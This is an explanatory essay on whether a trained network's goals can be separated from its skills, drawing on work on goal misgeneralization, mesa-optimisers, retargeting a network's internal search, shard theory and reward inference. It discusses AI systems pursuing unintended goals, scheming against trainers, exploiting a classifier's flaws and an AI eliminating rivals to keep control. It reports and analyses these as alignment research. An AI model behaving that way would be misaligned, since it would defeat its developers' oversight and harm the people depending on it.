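# Whether goals and capabilities are separable in a trained neural network

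## What would it mean for a network's goals and capabilities to be separable?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran right, clearing obstacles as it went. The natural summary is that the agent kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal. That may describe the network itself, which would then contain something like a goal and, separately, something like skill. Or it may only be a convenient way to describe the agent's behavior, as when people say that water seeks its own level.

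AI researchers disagree about whether a trained neural network's goals and capabilities are separable. If they are, the network has a distinct objective plus general skills that could serve other objectives. The opposing view is that the network is a mass of situation-specific responses, with no clear boundary between wanting something and knowing how to get it. Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes the separable case as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine" and the entangled case as a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by local circumstances. He suspects that humans are somewhere between the two and leaves open where networks fall. If a network has a goal slot, a developer who finds the wrong goal in it can replace the goal and keep everything else, and so can a thief who steals the network. If it has no slot, giving it a new goal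 means retraining its skills as well.

### Policies, rewards and weights

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state *s* and takes an action *a*, and a reward function scores the outcome. In the coin game, the reward was 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting less. The reward function is part of the training procedure, and training does not guarantee that the network acquires it as a goal. Here, a system's goal is what its behaviour tends to bring about across changed circumstances. A language model can be described in the same terms, with the text so far as the observation and the next word or word fragment as the action.

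Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a given state. A Q-value is the same estimate for a particular action in a particular state. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, sets out the standard rule for learning Q-values from experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that followed, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in that state. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. A learned Q-value combines information about where an action leads and what earned reward in training into a single number, and neither can be recovered from that number alone. An agent that acts on stored Q-values contains no reward function that could be replaced.

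In these systems, the policy or value function is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. Gradient descent sets the weights. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the training score, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this over many examples. This procedure has no separate step for goals, and it changes any weight that affects the score, regardless of what that weight contributes.

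Designers can build the separation into an agent. A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions with a world model and chooses among them by a reward function, so the two components can go wrong independently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model normally makes such an agent less prone to blunders, but makes it more competent at pursuing the wrong thing if the reward function is biased. A model-free agent, such as the coin agent, outputs actions or values directly, with no planner or world model from its designers. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* observes that a policy such an agent learned for one reward may be very bad for another. None of this is disputed, but people disagree about whether training can lead a network to form a division like the one inside a model-based agent without anyone designing it.

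### Possible agents and actual networks

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis concerns which agents are logically possible, and it would hold even if goals and capabilities were inseparable within every possible agent. For example, one network could play chess superbly to win and another could play superbly to lose, each after its own long training, with no way to turn either into the other without retraining it. Both combinations of skill and goal would exist, consistent with the orthogonality thesis, but neither network's goal would be separable from its skill.

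Bostrom noted that an agent's motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, and that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a strong form, on which an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. *The Obliqueness Thesis* translates this into program length, so that the code for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. This version comes closer to a claim about structure, but the essay rejects it, arguing that agents tend to have components that belong neither to values alone nor to beliefs alone. Even if the strong form were true, it would not settle how actual networks are organized,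 because gradient descent may never find a short, neatly divided program even where one exists.

### Five senses of separability

Someone who calls a network's goals and capabilities separable may have any of five claims in mind, and each calls for its own test.

| Sense | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A goal plus a level of skill predicts what the system does | Change the circumstances and see whether the same goal and skill still predict its behaviour |
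| Interventional | A small change redirects behaviour without loss of skill | Make the change, then measure both pursuit of the new goal and the old skills |
| Representational | The goal has its own activations | Read the goal from the activations, and check that the reading follows the goal and nothing else |
| Structural | The goal has its own weights | Find weights whose alteration affects what the system pursues and leaves its skills alone |
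| Developmental | Goals and skills can be learned or lost at different times | Track both through training, further training or damage |

The descriptive sense asks least. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, would make it do the task well. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does the task well with no tuning at all. They state outright that nothing inside the model need represent the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, put a number on the gap between what a system can do and what it does:

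goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return its capabilities allow − random return)

A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, however poor they are, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. The researchers tested eight language models on subtasks, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, and used the results to calculate how well each model should do at building towers if it made full use of its abilities. Most models did worse than this, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. The scores also differed from task performance. Skill and its use can therefore be distinguished in behaviour, but the result doesn't show whether they are separate in the network.

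Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score is objective. They think it reflects how well a formal model fits a system. A stone that cannot move gets as close to a piece of cheese as its abilities allow, so its optimal and random behaviour are the same. The numerator and denominator in the formula above are then both zero, and the score is undefined. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse is after this cheese, any cheese, or food in general. These are fair objections to inferring a goal from behaviour and assuming that the network holds it in that form. They have less force against the interventional sense, where a researcher makes a change and sees what happens.

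Interventional separability requires descriptive separability, because when we say that a change gave a system a new goal and left its skills intact, we are already describing the system in terms of goals and skills, both before and after the change. However, a system can be descriptively separable without being interventionally separable. For example, a giant table that lists the best move for every position in a maze behaves just like a skilled agent with a goal, but someone would have to rewrite most of the entries to send it to a different exit.

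Psychologists have long used a test of this kind, called reward devaluation, on animals. As Abel and Ho (2026) describe it in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the experimenter makes a rewarding outcome stop being rewarding, for instance by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot was acting on a goal, while one that keeps going there was acting on habit. Abel and Ho add a sharper version. Suppose a rat has one good route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, but if it combines the goals first and then plans a route, it gets all three. A network with a separable goal should therefore be able to pursue combinations of goals that it couldn't achieve by blending its old behaviours.

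Being able to read a goal from a network's activations does not mean that one can change it there. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes towards a goal square. They trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. A small two-layer classifier identified about 70% of the cells correctly and found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, though it tended to label neighbouring squares as the goal too. On mazes where it reached 76% accuracy, a linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier, reached 39%. They then overwrote activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Overwriting a single layer, at the kind of position where the classifiers had worked, had no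 effect. The model's choice of actions changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or the one just before the action. They call these patching experiments preliminary. The prompt had also told the model which square was the goal, making it a fact about the maze as much as an aim, so the result is evidence about where the model stores its current target but hardly any evidence about why it heads for targets.

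The coin agent shows that treating a network's value function as its goal can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's value function gave the highest scores to positions against the end wall. But when they made the wall passable, the policy took the agent through it all 114 times it got there.

The structural sense comes closest to implying the interventional one. If a goal has its own weights, editing only those weights can change the goal and leave capabilities intact. But the edit may leave the agent with no goal instead of a new one, because the remaining weights may work only with the old goal. The interventional sense does not imply the structural one. Changing a sentence in a prompt can redirect a language model without altering any weights, and a light round of further training can do so while changing every weight slightly. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor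 Accounts of Stage Models*, makes a related point about the psychologist Saul Sternberg's definition of a processing module as a part that one can modify without affecting other modules. Such modules are functions that run over time and need not be components with a location.

Even if a network stores its goal separately, a probe may not find it. A probe learns from differences between cases, so it would have nothing to learn from if the network pursued the same goal on every input. Goals may also be stored in places where nobody thinks to look. Aronowitz describes a woman who has given up her religion but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?" Although her stated values have changed, she still divides her options the same way, and this continues to affect what she eats. Similarly, if someone replaced the reward-like part of a network, traces of the old goal could remain in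 the distinctions that its world model draws.

Developmental evidence is the easiest to read too much into. If damage or retraining removes a goal and spares the skills, it does not follow that the two were separate parts. Neuropsychologists made that kind of inference about patients who had lost one ability and kept another, but Lupyan argues in *Commentary on Thomas* that contrasting deficits are not enough to infer underlying modules. One of his cases is a single network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from the spelling of words to their meanings. Cutting one set of connections hurt abstract words more, and cutting another set hurt concrete words more. The network had no module for either kind of word, but concrete words had more features of meaning and so benefited more from one of the two sets of connections. Nor does learning a goal and a set of skills at the same time show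 that they share parts, since gradient descent could build them in separate weights over exactly the same stretch of training.

### Cost, retention and range

Alignment researchers have suggested a definition that would make the interventional sense measurable. A network's goal would be the smallest set of parameters that can be changed to make the network optimise something meaningfully different without losing capability. This set is small for a planner with an explicit reward function, but for the giant table of maze moves it is most of the table, so by this definition the table has no separate goal.

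A set of parameters may be the wrong unit for the proposed definition, because an edit can change every entry of a large weight matrix and still take only a few numbers to specify. The definition can also misidentify the goal. For example, if an agent heads for whatever activates its coin detector, rewiring the detector to respond to gems will make the agent collect gems as skillfully as it collected coins. The definition would then count the detector as the agent's goal, though most people would call it part of the agent's perception. Requiring "no loss" is also too strict for real experiments, which nearly always find some.

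It is more useful to treat separability as a matter of degree, and to measure how much effort each change took and how much skill survived it. Effort can be measured in weights altered, training examples, computation or words in a prompt, and the natural comparison is with training a new network from scratch. The total should include the search for the change, since an edit to one number may have taken a million trials to find. Retained skill can be measured with a formula similar in form to the one Everitt and colleagues use. It is the altered network's score on the new goal minus the score of random behaviour, divided by the same difference for a network trained for that goal from the start. A fair test needs a goal that draws on the skills in question, because if the new goal is to stand still, a network that has lost all its skills could get full marks.

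Measuring how easily a network's goal can be changed and how much skill it keeps afterwards can mislead unless we also measure the range of goals it can be given. Suppose a network has memorised two unrelated policies, and a single activation selects between them. Flipping that activation is easy and loses no skill, but the network cannot be given any other goal. A thermostat has a wider range, but all its goals are temperatures. A wide range also has a drawback. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) argues that an agent ready for any goal must learn and keep a great deal of information that is useless for its present one. Even an agent that could be given any reward function based on its current state would have limits, since Abel and Ho cite a proof that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones match no reward function of that kind.

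## Why expect a clean split, and why expect none?

Gradient descent has no separate step for goals, so a network will divide into a goal and a set of skills only if that arrangement scores well in training and gradient descent can reach it in small steps. The two sides mostly disagree about whether these conditions hold.

### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for a split. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces is also an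 optimiser, the paper calls the network a "mesa-optimiser" (from the Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever gradient descent found that led to good scores. Such a network has at least the beginnings of a clean split between goals and capabilities, since its objective is distinct from its search procedure.

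Their argument that training might produce such a network starts from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of optimisation. They measure it in bits, each of which halves the set of candidate policies. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it on the spot. Suppose a task comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total and spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs. It must divide the rest among the variants, so each variant gets

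(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that P is 100 and f(x) is x². In a narrow task with two variants, the best choice is x = 1, which gives each variant 50.5 bits, barely more than the 50 it would get without search. In a varied task with 20 variants, the best choice is x = 10, which uses all of P for search and doubles each variant's share from 5 bits to 10.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the variants have nothing in common. Real tasks usually overlap. A habit that helps in one Go position helps in thousands of others, so stored habits are useful in more cases than the formula implies.

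Another argument for expecting search is simplicity. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a short program that can solve any maze. If training favours short descriptions, it may therefore produce a general maze solver even when it uses only one maze. Other pressures work against search. A penalty on running time favours stored heuristics, and because a half-built search algorithm may bring no benefit, gradient descent may never reach a complete one. Memory makes search easier, since a network that can save intermediate results has more time to search. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has this kind of memory. Whether trained networks do search is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because, as *Searching for Search* points out, researchers have clear examples of search but no good general account of it.

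### A search that accepts any target

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives a reason to expect that a network's search would accept different goals, though a search could also have one objective built in so deeply that nobody could change it. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Large problems tend to break into smaller ones of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner looks for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same method with a different endpoint. A search that accepts its goal as an input can call itself on each of these subproblems, so even an agent with one unchanging final goal would benefit from having one.

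Carlsmith infers a similar component from what people can do. People often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on their first attempt after someone describes it to them. He concludes that humans have some kind of reusable engine for means-ends reasoning, and that AIs able to match them across many tasks would have one too. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip, and observes that people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. However, people in such examples take on a new goal because it serves one they already have. This shows that they can aim their planning at almost any subgoal, but not that anyone could replace the motives that made them accept the offer.

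Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) turns the idea into a proposal for controlling AI, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a network contains a general-purpose search process and concepts that match human ones well enough to use. Researchers would find the concept they want the AI to pursue, such as what its user intends, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Someone would still have to choose a safe target, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

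Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, asked in the comments which part researchers would rewire. He argued that if the search is a subroutine the AI calls whenever it needs a plan, some other part must choose the search's target, and the AI's real aims would lie in that part. Wentworth answered that researchers should fix only the target of the outermost call and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this architecture and saw no strong reason why the method would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to depend more on tuning to their training domains.

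Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone with perfect tools for reading and editing the brain could easily retarget an adult human. Shah thought they couldn't, while Wentworth thought they could but said the result would be quite different from a normal person, because most people act from cached habits most of the time. If he is right about the habits, many of people's skills lie outside the search, and giving the search a new target would not redirect those skills.

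Wentworth also relies on a version of the simplicity argument. When a solution needs fewer parameters, more of the network's parameters are free to vary, so the solution takes up more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that one should then be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance collapses when a model is shrunk by more than a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free would already be a very large target for training, and that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters that someone could delete. Neither showed that the simplest solution would involve search, but Wentworth's points about heuristics made Vendrov much more inclined to expect search.

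### What a chess engine would keep

Search is hopeless on most problems without heuristics. As Shah put it, a model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in coming up with those plans, and the machinery that produces them may be specific to the goal it was trained on. If a network has only ever had one goal, gradient descent can build in shortcuts for that goal throughout training.

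Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics for a new problem. One method, called relaxation, is to ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the real one. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a rough guide to which corridor to try first. The same method works for any exit. He adds that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a person with little free time to look for a gap in the calendar first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

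A commenter on the retargeting proposal tested this reply by imagining that someone told the chess engine Stockfish to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is met before the first move, since a player starts with eight pawns and cannot gain any. The goal could instead give the engine a point for each of its own pawns still on the board after 40 moves, and nothing if the game ends sooner.

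| Part of the engine | Use for the pawn goal |
|---|---|
| Rules for legal moves | Fully reusable |
| Tree search, which looks ahead through moves and replies | Works with any way of scoring positions, but would assume an opponent who cares only about taking pawns |
| Shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves | Unreliable, because their designers tuned them for winning |
| Evaluation function, which estimates the chance of winning from a position | Some use, since a player who is losing tends to lose pawns, but misleading about sacrifices and about turning pawns into queens |
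| Endgame tables, which store the results of positions with few pieces | Useless as they stand, though the method of calculating them would work again with the new scoring |

If a simple pawn count replaced a chess engine's evaluation function, the engine would still detect a threat to a pawn several moves ahead, but it couldn't evaluate anything further off without retraining. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require an entirely parallel learning process, and that retargeted AIs would be far less competitive than specialised ones. Another participant replied that the AIs people worry about are general ones, which must handle tasks unlike those in their training. They might pursue a new goal less efficiently than the old one, but still well enough.

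Both sides therefore expect some loss of skill but disagree about how much. Wentworth's argument depends on training with a wide variety of problems, and Stockfish's developers have only ever tuned it to win at chess, so it is an unfavourable case for him. But it shows that even a system with an explicit search and a replaceable score can have much of its skill in parts that suit only the old goal.

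### Stored solutions and triggered values

A chess engine combines two ways of choosing actions. Direct optimisation, such as tree search, computes the best action for the current situation. Amortised optimisation uses a learned mapping from situations to good actions, such as a model-free agent's policy. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but applying it to a new case takes little. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best action, while an amortised one would only match the pattern of solutions in its training data more exactly. When the reward function changes, a direct optimiser can act on the new one at once, but an amortised one needs retraining.

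Developers may put up with this because fully separating an agent's goal from its other parts is inefficient, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in a passage quoted in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). Such an agent must learn information that matters only for other goals, and it cannot exploit the structure of its particular task or store answers to recurring problems. Specialising in a few tasks takes fewer resources. Millidge regards separation as a matter of degree, with different designs trading flexibility against efficiency. On this account, separation should be more useful where goals change often, much as search is more useful in the formula above when a task has many variants. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, and the main disagreement is about how varied a network's training has to be before the benefits of flexibility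 outweigh the loss of efficiency.

Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. This is a good reason not to build a goal slot by hand, but a weaker reason to think such training won't produce one, since evolution selects whole organisms and they still have distinct organs.

Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes what values might look like in a mind that learns by reinforcement. It treats values as influences that become active in particular contexts and affect decisions. When a child drinks juice and finds it rewarding, the thoughts that led to the juice become stronger. Over time they form a "juice shard", which becomes active in similar situations and bids for plans that lead to more juice, while other shards bid for other things. Lampreys seem to choose actions in a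 similar way. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain handle behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing from predators. Each sends a bid to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. Each region both carries out its behaviour and computes how strongly to bid for it, so the motivation for a behaviour and the ability to perform it are in the same region.

Shard theory still partly separates goals from knowledge. Shards bid on plans and use a world model to predict where those plans lead. Such an agent could have knowledge that serves many goals but no single goal to replace. Some readers think the theory fits simple reinforcement learners better than large systems, which might develop higher-level goals. Its proponents also expect planning to reconcile conflicting shards, and the more consistently an agent does this, the more it resembles an agent with a single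 goal.

### Goals as mechanisms and as descriptions

Belrose and Pope argue against the claim that AIs will probably learn to scheme against their trainers because so many possible goals would give them a reason to. They think this claim assumes "goal realism", the view that an AI's goal comes first and explains the rest of its behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns a collection of heuristics triggered by context, and that talk of its goals only summarises what it does.

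Their main example is a system that plans hospital operations. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit inner objective, but its behaviour also depends on the kinds of plan the language model tends to propose. Raising N makes the system better at finding plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, not more cunning at avoiding lawsuits. For example, it might pick a plan that tells staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

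The example is an effective argument against the idea that a system with an explicit objective must pursue it coherently. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, and said the assumption needed more work. But the hospital planner is a poor example of a system whose goal is inseparable from its skills. If someone replaced the classifier with one that predicts how well patients recover, the same language model would supply plans for the new criterion. The system could still choose only among the plans the language model offers, which is the limitation Shah raised about search.

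Critics also objected that reducing goals to something else does not abolish them. Physicists reduced heat to the motion of molecules without concluding that nothing is hot. If a goal turns out to be a mechanism inside a network, it is as real as the network's other mechanisms. Belrose and Pope anticipate this objection in a footnote. They argue that a goal cannot change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation, and take this as a sign that behaviour is the more basic level. However, the giant table of maze moves could match a planner's behaviour in every situation and still contain no goal that a small edit could change. Separability depends partly on whether such edits are possible, so behaviour cannot be the only level that matters.

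Belrose and Pope make a stronger case when they doubt that goals have precise contents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that a frog that snaps at flies is also snapping at small black dots, and that natural selection had no way to favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no perfectly determinate inner goal. An AI's goal could be vague in the same way. That would make it harder to say what the goal is, but researchers might still be able to redirect the mechanism that triggers the behaviour.

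### Between clean and messy

Carlsmith treats clean and messy goal-directedness as the ends of a spectrum. Systems near the messy end are built from brittle heuristics, which stop serving their apparent goal when circumstances change slightly. Pressure to adapt to many environments favours the clean end, while pressure to be quick and efficient in a few favours the messy one. For example, a bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts might fail in the cryptocurrency market. Since every real mind has limited resources and experience, he finds it plausible that even somewhat superhuman AIs will stay messy to some extent.

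Messiness can also affect how well an agent performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and physically fit people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred cares about neither the animals nor the money, but loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Fred would probably be better at the job, because Bob would handle the animals more gently and be distracted by his horror. Bob's compassion is one of his values, but it also affects what he notices and how he works. Carlsmith acknowledges that many people perform well for purely instrumental reasons, such as spies inside governments they despise.

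Bob's goals are only partly separable from his capabilities. He could easily decide to give his wages to a different cause, but he would find it much harder to stop feeling compassion while he worked. If an AI resembles him, a tiny adjustment to its weights is unlikely to redirect all its abilities towards a new goal. Carlsmith suggests that training might have to change its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention as well.

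### Selection pressure and strong orthogonality

A debate in 2026 concerned what happens to goals over time, as advanced AIs compete and modify themselves. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous lumpenspace (2026) accepts that a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips is logically possible, but doubts that realistic training and competition would produce one that lasts. As its understanding of physics improved, the agent would have to keep translating the everyday idea of a paperclip into new concepts. It would also have to resist changes that made its motives more adaptive, while competing with agents that had to do neither. Lumpenspace expects agents that value intelligence for its own sake to have the advantage. As weak evidence that goals change as intelligence grows, lumpenspace cites humans, who were selected for reproduction but use birth control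 and build particle colliders.

Some critics replied that the selection argument doesn't refute strong orthogonality, which they read as a claim about what a designer who understood intelligence deeply could build. They thought it obvious that competition favours some goals over others. Other critics argued that competition also penalises unnecessary intelligence, because thinking uses energy, and that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

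The hardest objection, according to lumpenspace, is that an AI with a crude goal might need to win only once. If it eliminated its rivals, nothing would be left to select against it. The essay answers that keeping control would itself be a difficult problem requiring great intelligence. That may be true, but a paperclip maximiser could want intelligence to keep control and still have paperclips as its final goal.

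The essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes, but it offers no experiments that test for them. Even if goals shift as agents become more intelligent, the goal could still be a separate component at every stage, with each round of self-modification overwriting the previous goal.

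## Can behaviour alone reveal which part is the goal?

Even if a network's goal and skills are separate, its behaviour alone does not determine which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the result holds even for an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation.

They were writing about people. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, and most of these methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. Real human mistakes are systematic, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without assuming how rational the person is. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which covers what it wants, and a planner p, which covers how it turns wants into actions, biases included. Formally,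 a planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if

p(R) = π

Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no method of inference works without assumptions. For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is enough to prove this.

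Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring rewards from behaviour. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the agent's preferences. Two different rewards may favour the same route through one maze, but an observer can tell them apart by putting a perfectly rational agent in enough mazes. More mazes do not help if the observer is unsure how rational the agent is.

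Consider an agent that has one state and two possible actions, and always goes left.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Action | Action if someone swaps the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Left | Right |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Left | Right |
| Fixed rule, "go left" | Any | Any | Left | Left |

All three planners fit the agent's behaviour and differ only in what the agent would do if its reward changed. Watching the agent shows the planner's output for one reward function, but interventional separability depends on the planner's output for other reward functions.

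Confusing a maximiser with a minimiser is disastrous for an assistant trying to give people what they want, since it might work for the exact opposite. It matters much less to someone who wants to retarget a network, because both planners have a reward that one could replace, and a single trial would show whether the network maximises or minimises it. The fixed rule is the main obstacle to retargeting, because it has no working goal to replace.

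### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference does not single out the right pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair.

Suppose someone has the shortest program for any pair that fits π. One extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for π itself. A few more short instructions then turn π into any of these degenerate pairs:

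- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes whichever action pays least, with the greedy planner's rewards negated.

Each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits, although none of them sensibly describes what the agent wants. Opposite goals are just as hard to exclude. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does whatever p would do. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so every pair has a counterpart with the opposite reward and almost the same length. Also counting running time doesn't help, since a planner that always returns π runs about as fast as π.

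The proof assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. It also shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. For instance, a correct account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

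A critic objected that the right pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Every degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because its program for π would contain the right pair. The critic added that the same construction would undermine physics, because a "law" that lists every event needs no initial conditions. A co-author of the theorem replied that the right pair also implies which of a person's actions are mistakes, which takes information the policy alone does not supply.

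The critic's scenario is plausible for some trained networks. If gradient descent has produced a search with an explicit objective, the shortest description of the network's behaviour may well be that search with that objective. But that description would be only a few instructions shorter than the fixed rule, and the difference could disappear in a different programming language.

### Measures that assume a planner

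Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Attempts to measure goal-directedness from behaviour depend on such assumptions.

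Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculated the probability that a triangle moving around a grid was an agent pursuing a goal and not a "device" reacting to its surroundings. Starting from even odds, the formula is

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The calculation needs a map of the grid, a set of candidate goals and a set of possible devices. The candidate goals were four coloured balloons, and an agent took the best route to one of them, apart from random errors. A device chose each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.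 One that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, but avoiding walls was not among the four candidate goals.

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. They also point out that it can be very natural to describe a purely reactive system in terms of goals. For example, the policy network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plays well without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A high probability of agency is therefore evidence only for descriptive separability.

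MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. For a single decision, their measure is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

Here π_β is a policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β represents how rational the agent is, and the average is taken over the agent's actual behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β gives an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

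A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. For the same reason, an agent that always goes left gets the maximum score both for the goal of going left and for the goal of going right. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This convention would exclude agents that minimise a goal, such as the mouse that avoids the cheese, but it wouldn't reveal anything new about them.

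MacDermott and colleagues' method requires a utility function or a family of them, a choice of which variables the goal may concern, and the ability to run different policies in the environment. The choice of variables matters because, if a goal can concern the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for perfectly achieving the goal of doing what it does. This is the greedy degenerate pair again. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

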